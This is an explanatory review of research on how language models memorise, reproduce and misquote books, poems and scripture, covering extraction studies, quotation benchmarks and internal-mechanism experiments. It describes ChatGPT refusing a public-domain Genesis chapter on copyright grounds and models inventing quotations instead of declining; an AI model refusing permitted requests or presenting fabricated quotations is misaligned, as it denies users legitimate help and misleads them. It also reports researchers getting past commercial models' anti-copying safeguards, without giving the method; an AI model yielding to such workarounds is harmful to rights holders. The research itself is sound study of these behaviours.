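If a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, once the earlier ones are in place, it will reproduce the whole continuation exactly in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰), or about once in 194. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. That threshold is much too low for someone who wants an accurate quotation, since getting all 50 tokens right half the time takes an average of about 98.6% per token.

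But even 0.1% is far too high to be luck. To check this, the researchers ran Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ percent. A model that hasn't memorised a passage therefore has practically no chance of producing 50 tokens of it word for word, even when given the preceding sentences. It may get the gist right, but a quotation of that length will almost certainly contain an error.

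The results varied widely by book and model. This table gives the share of two novels that a model could reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
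| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The training data for all three models included Books3, so each model was trained on both novels. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, so an average over the whole collection would hide how much memorisation varies between books.

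The 43.3% for *Harry Potter* is the most useful figure in the table for quotation, because it covers passages that the model would reproduce exactly at least half the time when sampling. A program that searches for the most probable text can do better. Cooper and colleagues used one to generate the entire 304-page novel from the first few words of its opening sentence. The result scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect copy. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

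### What commercial models reproduced

Commercial chatbots are harder to study because researchers can't see the probabilities and the companies add safeguards against copying. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book and then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards.

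The researchers scored each attempt by the share of the book that the model reproduced in near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words each. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and all four models failed at the first step on one of those books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*.

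The longest unbroken stretch says more about quotation than the total does, since few people quote a whole book. These are the figures in words:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

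Each number comes from a single run, and the researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the four companies. It does show that commercial models in 2025 could sometimes repeat thousands of words with hardly a mistake. The companies have since released newer models, which may have memorized more text or may block more of it from being repeated.

A "near-verbatim" passage can still contain errors that would spoil a quotation. In *The Catcher in the Rye*, Holden Caulfield says that old people can get "a big bang out of buying a blanket". Grok reproduced the surrounding paragraph almost perfectly but changed "bang" to "kick". The passage would still score well as a near-verbatim match, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the change, since "kick" is now the more usual word.

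Models also often reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then drifted from the book's text while keeping its characters, plot and themes. Early mistakes probably led to later ones, because once a few sentences are wrong, the context no longer matches any page that the model has memorised. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the first sentence of each later chapter, they recovered text that the earlier attempts had missed, so the model had memorised more than it first produced.

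GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* contained no long stretch of the original. Where George R. R. Martin wrote "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood," GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees". It also had the young knight Waymar Royce whisper "For the Watch" before his last fight, when in the novel he says "Dance with me then." Other characters say "For the Watch" in a well-known scene four books later, which may be where the model got it. Someone who asked for Royce's last words and got that answer would have a fabricated quotation that many fans might accept.

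### From continuing a passage to answering a question

In both studies the researchers supplied the true opening. A user who asks "What did Orwell say about truth?" supplies none of Orwell's words, so the model has to choose a passage and produce its beginning unaided. A model might finish a certain passage correctly 90% of the time once it has the first ten words, but start its answer with those words only 20% of the time. It would then give the exact passage in 18% of its answers, even though its score on an extraction test would be close to 90%.

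A model can repeat much more of a book when the prompt contains more of the book's actual text. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce, in pieces, about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of the novel to start from, and nearly 80% when given 800. The model had memorized most of the wording, but a short excerpt was not enough to bring it out. A question about the novel's themes would presumably work even less well.

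A request for an Orwell quotation about truth also has no single right answer, because he wrote about the subject in novels, essays and letters. Many websites credit him with versions of "In a time of universal deceit, telling the truth is a revolutionary act", which nobody has found in his work. A model could memorise that line perfectly and still be wrong to attribute it to him. Extraction tests can't detect this error because they always begin with text that the author wrote.

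Extraction tests can also make a chatbot look worse at quoting than it is. In *ParaPO* (2025), Chen, Brahman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, before and after other researchers trained it into the chat assistant Tulu 3. One test gave the model part of a book to continue, and its success rate fell from 16.0% to 1.2%. The other asked for the opening of a named public-domain book or for a named poem. The share of answers that got at least half of the first 50 words right, in order, hardly changed, from 26.5% to 28.0%. Chat training teaches a model to respond to requests rather than continue a text, so failure on the first test may be a poor measure of what the model can quote on request.

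Requests for poems are closer to ordinary use, because people do ask for a poem by name. D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, asked four early models for 240 English-language poems by 60 poets published in the United States. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, retrieved 71 when they gave the title and poet, 72 when they gave the first line and poet, and 26 when they gave only the first line. Google's PaLM retrieved at most ten, and Pythia 12B and OpenAI's GPT-2 retrieved none.

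These scores are generous. D'Souza and Mimno accepted a poem if its edit distance from the original was up to 30% of its length, so a 600-character sonnet could pass with 180 characters of errors. They wanted to allow for differences in punctuation and between editions, but their test doesn't show how many of the 72 poems a reader could safely have copied.

When given only a poem's first line, the model often invented the rest, even if it had memorized the real poem. When PaLM received only "I, too, sing America", its continuation included "the amber waves of grain", a phrase from "America the Beautiful". PaLM reproduced the real poem when the researchers asked for the one by Langston Hughes that begins with that line. The request and the poet's name indicated which of the two familiar texts to continue.

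A newer poetry test comes closer to asking what a writer said about a subject. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *GhazalBench*, tested models on the medieval Persian poets Hafez and Saadi, whose verses Iranians often quote in conversation. A model received the poet's name and the first half of a couplet and had to supply the second half. The researchers ran a similar test on consecutive lines of Shakespeare's sonnets. The percentages count a line as correct if it is exact or has up to about a fifth of its characters wrong:

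| Model | Hafez | Saadi | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5% | 2.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | not tested | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.1% | 0.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.7% | not tested | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2% | not tested | 6.0% |

In another version of the Persian test, the models also received a prose explanation of the missing line. This raised GPT-5.2's score on Hafez from 44.5% to 51.6%, but when the researchers reworded the explanation to share fewer words with the original, the score fell back to 44.5%. Being given a line's meaning apparently did little to help the model produce its words, so someone who remembers the point of a quotation may not be able to get the exact text from a chatbot.

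Meaning was far more useful for recognizing the right line among three candidates. With the explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 99.3% of the time, although it could write the line itself in only 7.1% of cases. A chatbot may therefore be more reliable at confirming a quotation than at producing one, at least when the genuine wording is among the options. This kind of recognition offers much less protection if a user gives only one version and it is slightly wrong.

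### Verses from the Quran and the Hadith

Scripture is a good test of exact quotation because it has a fixed wording and its readers care about every word. The most detailed test covers the Quran and the Hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025), in *IslamicEval 2025*, asked six models 251 questions in Arabic and told them to support their answers with quotations from both. One question asked for evidence that prophets do not know the unseen. Like the request about Orwell and truth, this requires the model to choose the passage as well as recall it.

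Experts in Islamic studies then marked every quoted verse and hadith as correct or incorrect. They corrected the incorrect ones where they could and labeled those they couldn't correct as wrong.

| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with extra training | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| The same Gemma with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
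| Jais 13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

Alarmingly, only three of the 564 hadiths that Llama 3.1 8B produced were correct (last row). Its poor recall did not reduce how much it quoted. Jais, an Arabic-focused model, was also often wrong but quoted much less.

All six are small models, and more capable models do better. Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, found that most small open models reproduced fewer than 1% of Quranic verses exactly, while the best commercial models reached 69%. Even the best models therefore got nearly a third of verses wrong, although the Quran is one of the most widely copied books in the world. This may be partly because the test required an exact match, and Arabic diacritics, the small marks that show vowels and other details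 of pronunciation, are easy to get wrong.

IslamicEval was also a competition to build programs that find and repair misquotations. A program that declared every wrong quotation beyond repair would have scored 67.5% on the correction task, which means the experts had found no original to restore for about two-thirds of the wrong quotations in the test set. Those quotations were fabricated, and the remaining third were altered. The fabricated share is probably this high because some of the models were weak, since a model with a better memory should produce relatively more altered quotations.

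The best team scored 68.2% on correction, barely more than it would have scored by giving up every time. Results were better for detection, where the best program judged 89.8% of quotations correctly, compared with 70% for a program that accepted everything. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin propose running several models and withholding judgment on a quotation when they disagree.

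Evidence on the Bible is thinner. Premier Christian News quotes Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible app YouVersion, as saying that the best model misquotes Scripture "at least 15% of the time", even in the most popular translations, and that some models do so up to 60% of the time. He gave no method in the article, so it's unclear whether a changed comma counts as a misquotation. The Bible's many translations also make it harder to quote correctly, because a model can blend two of them into a verse that no Bible contains.

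A quotation from scripture also needs a correct reference. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), which describes a competition on errors in Arabic answers, notes that an answer about Islam can be right on the main point but give the wrong verse number, quotation or attribution. The second edition of IslamicEval, introduced in *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, therefore splits each citation into the verse, the text of the hadith, the chain of people who passed it down and the source the model gives.

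### What makes a text easy to recall

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported predictor of what a model memorises. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) found in *Speak, Memory* that how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised a book depended on how often its passages appeared on the web. The 2025 book-extraction study shows the same effect within a single book. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still reproduce a few parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were passages Coates had quoted, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

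Similarly, the seven largest models in the study, from four developers, had all memorised the same two passages in *Beloved*, both containing lines that people often quote online. A model can therefore quote a book correctly without having seen it, by learning the lines from quotation pages, reviews and social media, but it will also learn any mistakes in those sources.

Famous works usually appear often in training data, but not always. Although Iranians know the classic poets Hafez and Saadi well, GPT-5.2 completed 17 times as many couplets by Hafez as by Saadi. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh suspect that the training data contain far more of Hafez, but they can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish its data. For American poetry, D'Souza and Mimno found that the best predictor of whether ChatGPT knew a poem was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*,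 a standard college textbook. The length of the poet's Wikipedia page was a weaker predictor. A model may therefore be more likely to misquote a living poet who has won many recent prizes than a minor Victorian whom teachers have assigned for decades.

Repetition helps models remember some details of a source more than others. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models recall academic papers, reports that they recall the title and first author steadily more accurately as the number of citations rises, but finds no such trend for the year. Other writers repeat a famous title word for word thousands of times, while the year is one of a few dozen plausible numbers. A model may well, therefore, quote a source exactly but give the wrong date or page number.

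The position of a passage matters less than the commercial models' drift might suggest. Those models did best near the beginning partly because the researchers had supplied the opening text. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B genuine text from every part of *1984*, they found high probabilities throughout the novel. The two well-known places in *Beloved* are also deep inside the book. Famous first lines are easy to recall because people quote them, and a famous line from the middle has the same advantage over an ordinary sentence from the second page.

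Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Coates's book, and the 8B version much less. In an informal Bible test (*results with responses*), the 70B and 405B versions reproduced six verses of Lamentations from the King James Bible, and the 8B version failed. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall of facts also rises with model size, and with how common the topic is.

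However, size is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised when comparing models from different developers. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba managed about 4% and 6%. In the Quran test, ALLaM got 84% of verses right with fewer parameters than Llama 3.1 8B, which got 5%. The choice of training texts, and how often they are repeated, can matter more than a large difference in size. Newer Llama models had also memorised more than older ones of about the same size. A larger model also recalls little more of a text that is rare in the training data, as the figures for *Sandman Slim* show.

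### Filters against copying

A chatbot may also misquote a book because its developer doesn't want it to repeat long passages from copyrighted books. Tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed several kinds of safeguard. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material. GPT-4.1 refused to continue. Grok stopped partway through *1984* and offered instead to "continue the narrative in a way that respects the source material".

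These safeguards don't always match copyright law. In July 2023, ChatGPT sometimes refused, on copyright grounds, to give D'Souza and Mimno a poem that it had given them before. Beliefnet (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to read out the second chapter of Genesis. ChatGPT cited copyright and offered a summary instead, although the King James translation is in the public domain in the United States.

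A refusal doesn't mislead anyone about a writer's words, but a safeguard could if it changed the wording without telling the user. A passage the model had memorized would then appear in quotation marks with slightly different wording. No one appears to have shown that this happens in a commercial chatbot. The closest case is Grok's offer to replace Orwell's text with new text, but Grok disclosed the change.

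The best indirect evidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who wanted to stop models from accidentally copying text in tasks such as story writing. They identified passages that a model had memorised, used a larger model to paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the copying of book passages from 15.6% to 1.6%, but it also cut quoting on request from 26.5% to 1.5%. A plain instruction not to copy had a milder effect on Tulu 3, reducing quoting on request from 28.0% to 17.3%.

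There is too little evidence to blame chatbots' misquotations on this, because the experiment used small research models and the companies don't say whether they train their own in a similar way. The score also records only that the right words were missing. A model that declined to answer would have failed, as would one that put a paraphrase in quotation marks, but only the second would have misled the user. Researchers could test the explanation by asking a chatbot for short quotations from two groups of books that are equally common online, one in copyright and the other in the public domain. If a filter alters wording, the quotations from copyrighted books should contain more small changes.

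The loss is avoidable in principle. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Tulu 3 that followed an instruction to allow or forbid copying. It gave acceptable quotations for 27.5% of requests when copying was allowed, almost exactly as many as before the training, and for 10.5% when copying was forbidden.

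## How memorised wording differs from wording rebuilt from its gist

Two misquotations can fail an exact-match test for different reasons. Grok had evidently memorised Holden Caulfield's paragraph but changed one word, "bang", to "kick". Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's sentence kept her argument but few of her words, so it looks rebuilt from gist. Researchers have developed ways to measure near misses like Grok's, and have altered the internal workings of models to see how this affects memorised text.

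### Nearly certain of almost the right words

In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues published a method for measuring how likely a model is to produce any close version of a passage. As in the earlier book tests, they gave a model 50 tokens and examined the next 50. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if its edit distance from the original was at most five tokens.

There are too many close versions of a passage to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing two tokens in a 50-token passage can produce more than a trillion different texts. Running the model repeatedly and counting the near misses is also impractical, because a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

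Cooper and colleagues therefore search only the most likely continuations. Their program extends the given text with each of the 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. It then extends those in the same way until it has added 50 tokens. For books, it also drops any candidate that can no longer finish within five edits of the original passage. It then adds up the probabilities of the near-verbatim continuations it found. The total is a minimum because the search may have discarded others.

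The search finds most of what matters because a memorised passage rarely departs from the model's first choices. Any token other than the first choice has a probability of at most one half, and ten such probabilities multiplied together come to less than 0.1%, the researchers' threshold for memorisation. A continuation above the threshold can therefore depart from the first choice at most nine times in 50 tokens.

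One passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much an exact-match test can miss. The researchers' copy of the novel contained the words "moments even that afternoon whe Daisy tumbled short of his dreams". When they gave Llama 2 70B the preceding text, the exact continuation had a probability of zero, but versions within five edits had a combined probability of at least 0.863. One version, which differed from the copy only in having "when" instead of "whe", accounted for 0.628.

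The model had corrected a typing error. It would write the correct passage in about six of ten attempts, and all six would fail a test against the faulty copy. The faulty passage had a probability of exactly zero because the sampling method ignores all but the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The misspelling evidently required a token outside the top 40, which made the product of the token probabilities zero for the whole passage.

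In other passages, the differences were mostly in spelling, punctuation or minor syntax. The model was more likely to write "honeycomb" than the "honey-comb" in the researchers' copy of *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Cooper and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from several editions. But changing a single word can introduce a factual error. The open model OLMo 2 13B continued a standard Wikipedia paragraph about the Academy Awards almost perfectly, but changed the "Executive Committee" for international films to the "Award Committee".

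The researchers tested 13,390 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* on three sizes of Llama 2. The table counts the passages that reached the 0.1% threshold:

| Model | Within five edits | Exact wording also reached 0.1% | Only the near-verbatim total reached 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 240 | 164 | 76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 535 | 327 | 208 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4,324 | 2,718 | 1,606 |

The largest model had memorised nearly a third of the passages by this measure. For 1,289 of them, the exact wording had a probability of zero. Among the passages that all three models had memorised, the median near-verbatim probability rose from 0.037 in the smallest model to 0.693 in the largest.

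Larger models are not always more likely to reproduce the exact words rather than a close variant. For *The Great Gatsby*, the exact wording's typical share of the near-verbatim probability fell as the models grew. For Pythia models tested on emails from the energy company Enron, that share rose with model size, from about 5% to 62%. Cooper and colleagues leave the reasons for future work.

They also tested the Llama models on 10,457 passages from a book outside the training data, and none reached the threshold, even with five edits allowed. Seeing the preceding sentences is apparently not enough for a model to get within five edits of the next 50 tokens. A long, nearly correct quotation is therefore good evidence that the model has memorised the passage. A short one is much weaker evidence, because five edits could change half of a ten-token quotation.

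### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Language models reproduce some passages much more easily than others. In a 2024 study, Prashanth and colleagues gave Bible quotations and software licences as typical memorised texts, and tried to sort memorised passages by why a model can repeat them. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens from it, produced the next 32 without an error.

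The researchers divided the memorised passages into three categories:

| Category | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six duplicates in the Pile | Software licences, liturgy, standard webpage text |
| Reconstruction | Fewer duplicates, but the text repeats itself or counts in regular steps | Chapter lists, computer code |
| Recollection | All other memorised passages | Legal and religious texts, code with looser patterns |

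Among rare passages, the memorised ones are much more predictable to a model than the others, but among heavily copied passages, predictability no longer separates memorised from unmemorised text. They drew the line at six duplicates because this contrast was greatest there.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest.

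Each extra copy of a rare passage made it more likely to be memorised, but once a passage had passed the cut-off for rarity, further copies made hardly any difference. This suggests that the first few copies matter most. However, the statistical model assumed linear effects, so it could have missed a benefit that tails off gradually.

A predictable continuation was more likely to be memorised in all three categories. The effect of the prompt's predictability is less clear. In their detailed results, Prashanth and colleagues associate unusual prompts with both recitation and recollection, and suggest that an unusual prompt works like an index entry because only one continuation ever follows it. But in their introduction, they say that predictable prompts help recitation.

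Rare tokens made recollection less likely. If this holds for quotations in general, a sentence that appears only a few times in the training data will be harder to memorise when it contains an unusual name or word. People often quote a sentence because of such a word.

Reconstruction in this narrow sense differs from rebuilding from gist. A model can continue "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" perfectly in a text it has never seen, because the pattern allows only one continuation. Many wordings fit the gist of a remark, so a model rebuilding the remark from its gist will probably not choose the original one. The taxonomy covers only exact reproductions, so it would exclude most quotations rebuilt from gist.

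### Testing the categories against attention weights

The three categories are defined by rules about the text, so a model may not process them in three different ways. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) looked for differences in the attention weights of Pythia models. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one.

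The weights for a passage form a grid, much like an image. Dentan and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to classify passages from these grids. If two categories involve different processing, the networks should distinguish them. The researchers tried 54 ways of dividing the passages into categories, always with unmemorised text as one category, and judged each division by its worst-scoring category.

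Prashanth's taxonomy scored 64.7%, and recollection was its weakest category. The best division scored 89.0% and split memorised text into just two kinds, "guess", in which the preceding text determines roughly half or more of the continuation, and "recall", which covered everything else.

Part of that improvement comes from having fewer classes to confuse. The gap is still large after adjusting for chance, with the best four-class division scoring 63.7% and the best three-class division scoring 83.6%. The new definition of "guess" contributes little to the gap, because the score was already 87.7% when the researchers kept Prashanth's rule for reconstruction and merged the other two categories. The evidence therefore mainly supports treating recitation and recollection as one category.

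Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after only a few exposures may be an illusion, because many passages that seem rare have near-copies elsewhere in the training data or follow patterns that the simple rules don't catch. The two best divisions did not use the number of duplicates, so extra copies may make memorisation more likely without changing how the model retrieves the text.

The networks relied mostly on the model's lower layers to recognize "guess" passages, and on links between neighboring tokens in the upper layers to recognize "recall" passages. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't switch off those layers to see whether the model stopped reproducing the text. They also studied only attention, and only in Pythia. Their word "guess" is as easy to misread as "reconstruction", because it describes text that the model reproduced exactly, not a quotation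 that a chatbot invented.

### Changing one token in the prompt

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a very small open model. They found 442 paragraphs for which the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They then replaced the prompt tokens one at a time with random ones.

A single replacement in the prompt sometimes caused the model to make an error sooner. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, reduced the number of correct tokens before the first error by 45. The count stops at the first error even if the model then returns to the original, so those 45 tokens were not necessarily all wrong.

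The altered continuations were mostly grammatical and sensible, and Stoehr and colleagues regard them as acceptable paraphrases. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to showing a model switch from memorised wording to new wording with a similar meaning. A reader could not have detected the switch from the fluency of the text. On average, though, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than others, so most small changes to a prompt did less damage than this change did.

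The researchers also tried to remove the memorised paragraphs by adjusting only the 0.1% of weights that their measurements linked most strongly to memorisation. The model largely stopped reproducing the paragraphs, and its other output changed less than when they adjusted every weight. Adjusting a random 0.1% didn't work. Training the model to give a paraphrase instead was harder than making it forget the original.

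One component in a low layer stood out in several of their analyses. It attends mainly to rare tokens, which fits the idea that distinctive words help a model find a memorised passage. But Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the same paragraphs were computer code. The component may therefore matter more for the regular syntax of code than for prose, and it would be premature to call it the place where models store quotations.

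### Memorised passages are partly rebuilt

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) created pairs of almost identical models to find out what a model stores. They continued training a partly trained Pythia model twice on the same data, except that one copy also saw a set of new texts at regular intervals. Any difference between the two copies should then come from those texts.

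In one experiment, researchers prompted a model with the words that triggered a text it had memorised. They then replaced the model's internal state at one of those words with the state from an unrelated text. If the next memorised token depended on that word, it should have changed. Some tokens changed, but others stayed the same after every replacement. Those tokens often depended on nearby grammar instead, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one.

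The model that had never seen the texts could also predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens. In another experiment, the researchers copied internal states into this model from the one that had memorised the texts. It then often produced the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row, so no single state seems to contain a whole passage.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model may store information about only some of the tokens and fill in the rest with its general knowledge of language. If so, even a perfect quotation from memory is partly rebuilt, and memorised wording differs from wording rebuilt from gist only in how much is stored. For a memorised passage, the model has stored enough to fill in the remaining tokens correctly, while for a remark rebuilt from gist it has stored perhaps the subject and a favorite phrase.

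This would explain errors such as Grok's "kick". If the model fails to recall one word, it fills in a common alternative from its general knowledge of English, and can still recall the words that follow. No one has traced that error, so this is only a plausible account.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much a model can memorise from a single exposure. In a setup more favourable than ordinary training, a model with 6.9 billion weights could repeat at most about 12 tokens in a row, on average, from a text it had seen once. Models up to that size are therefore very unlikely to reproduce word for word a remark that appeared in only one newspaper article. Much larger models might do better.

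Huang and colleagues were pessimistic about removing memorised text, arguing that it is so bound up with general language ability that removing it would damage the model. They applied three removal methods, including the one Stoehr and colleagues had used, and then varied the prompts by shifting their position or replacing words with similar ones. With two of the methods, the share of 50-token passages they could fully recover rose from 22% to 56%. A model that has apparently lost a passage may still produce it when given a different prompt.

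### Removing memorised wording with loss curvature

More recent work challenges part of that argument. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed much of the memorised text from OLMo 2 7B while leaving many of its other abilities nearly intact.

Loss measures a model's prediction error during training, and curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a particular direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change spoils the exact wording. But those directions differ between passages, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that the model uses for most texts, such as those involved in grammar, remain curved in the average.

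Merullo and colleagues calculated the average curvature over about 20 million tokens and split some of the model's weights into components, ordered from most curved to flattest. They deleted the flattest components in three of the upper layers, then asked the model to continue texts that it had previously reproduced almost every time.

Exact reproduction of passages from the training data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose their settings, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An older removal method that relies on examples of memorised text left 60% of the quotations intact, so it had mostly suppressed texts like those examples.

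In the quotation test, the model received all but the last eight tokens of each quotation. After the change removed the stored wording, only about 8% of the endings had one or two errors, and 76% had three or more. Near misses were rare even though the model had most of the quotation, which supports the idea that they usually come from memory.

However, the scores measure only wording, not whether the new endings kept the meaning of the old ones. The experiment therefore can't establish that the gist remains when the exact words are lost.

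The effect on other tasks gives some indication. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still use a document in its context, which suggests that reading from a source depends much less on the deleted components than recitation does. The effect on recall of facts was in between. Accuracy barely fell on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies. The researchers didn't test knowledge of people's views, but if it behaves like knowledge of other facts, the gist of a famous person's views would survive better than the gist of an obscure person's.

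A simpler method that trims the weights without calculating curvature did about as well on the 7B model, leaving 17.5% of the quotations intact, so curvature itself may not be essential. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have erased any memorised text completely. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match rose from about 7 tokens to 13, and they expect that further training could bring some memorised text back.

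Memorised wording is separable enough to suppress without ruining the model, but suppressing it weakens arithmetic and factual recall, which shows that it shares components with those abilities. The results therefore don't fully refute Huang and colleagues.

The nearest follow-up from 2026, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studies image generators. It measures how the loss changes with the image instead of with the weights. It finds that curvature can indicate when a model has begun to memorise its training set, but can't show how many copies of a particular image the training set contained. The result doesn't carry over directly to text, but it is a reason to be cautious about using curvature to judge whether a model has memorised a particular quotation.

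### From laboratory prompts to a chatbot's false quotation

These experiments make it reasonable to treat a long quotation that nearly matches the original as memorised wording recalled with errors, and a fluent sentence that shares few words with the original as wording rebuilt from its gist. Applying this distinction to a commercial chatbot still relies on several assumptions that nobody has tested.

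One problem is that most of the experiments on models' internals used Pythia, GPT-Neo or OLMo, the largest of which had 12 billion weights. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the leading chatbots because the companies behind them don't publish the weights or training data. The findings on *The Great Gatsby* also show that the balance between exact and near-verbatim wording can shift as models grow.

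The prompts also differ from those of someone asking a chatbot for a quotation, because nearly every test supplied the true beginning of a passage, as the book-extraction studies did.

Most importantly, researchers in these experiments can measure how far a continuation has drifted from a known original, such as *The Great Gatsby*, but a fabricated quotation has no original to compare it with. Finding no close match in the training data would show that the model hadn't memorised the remark, but not whether it had built it from the speaker's real views, from other people's descriptions of them or from little more than a familiar name.

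A more direct test is possible with OLMo 2, because its training data is public. Researchers could ask a chat version of the model for quotations on many subjects and search the training data for each quotation. They could then delete the components that Merullo and colleagues identified and ask again. If the correct quotations came from memorised text and the false ones from gist, most of the correct ones should disappear, but the model should still produce false ones about as fluently as before.

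## Why a model invents a quotation instead of declining

A chatbot that hasn't memorised a quotation and has no document to copy from often invents one instead of saying that it doesn't have one. Similarly, ChatGPT named a source for every excerpt in the Tow Center's 2025 test and never declined. This happens partly because of the computations inside the model and partly because of how developers train and test it.

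### The default refusal and the familiar name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of those computations. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a sport or an unfamiliar surname. They trained a more readable model with 30 million features to imitate part of Claude, then traced which features strengthened or weakened others. Because the tracing describes the imitation rather than Claude, they tested its predictions by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself and seeing how the answer changed.

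Lindsey and colleagues began with a name that Claude had no information about. When Claude had only to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", because a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport. When the researchers asked Claude the same question as a user would, it apologized and said that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They attribute the difference to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

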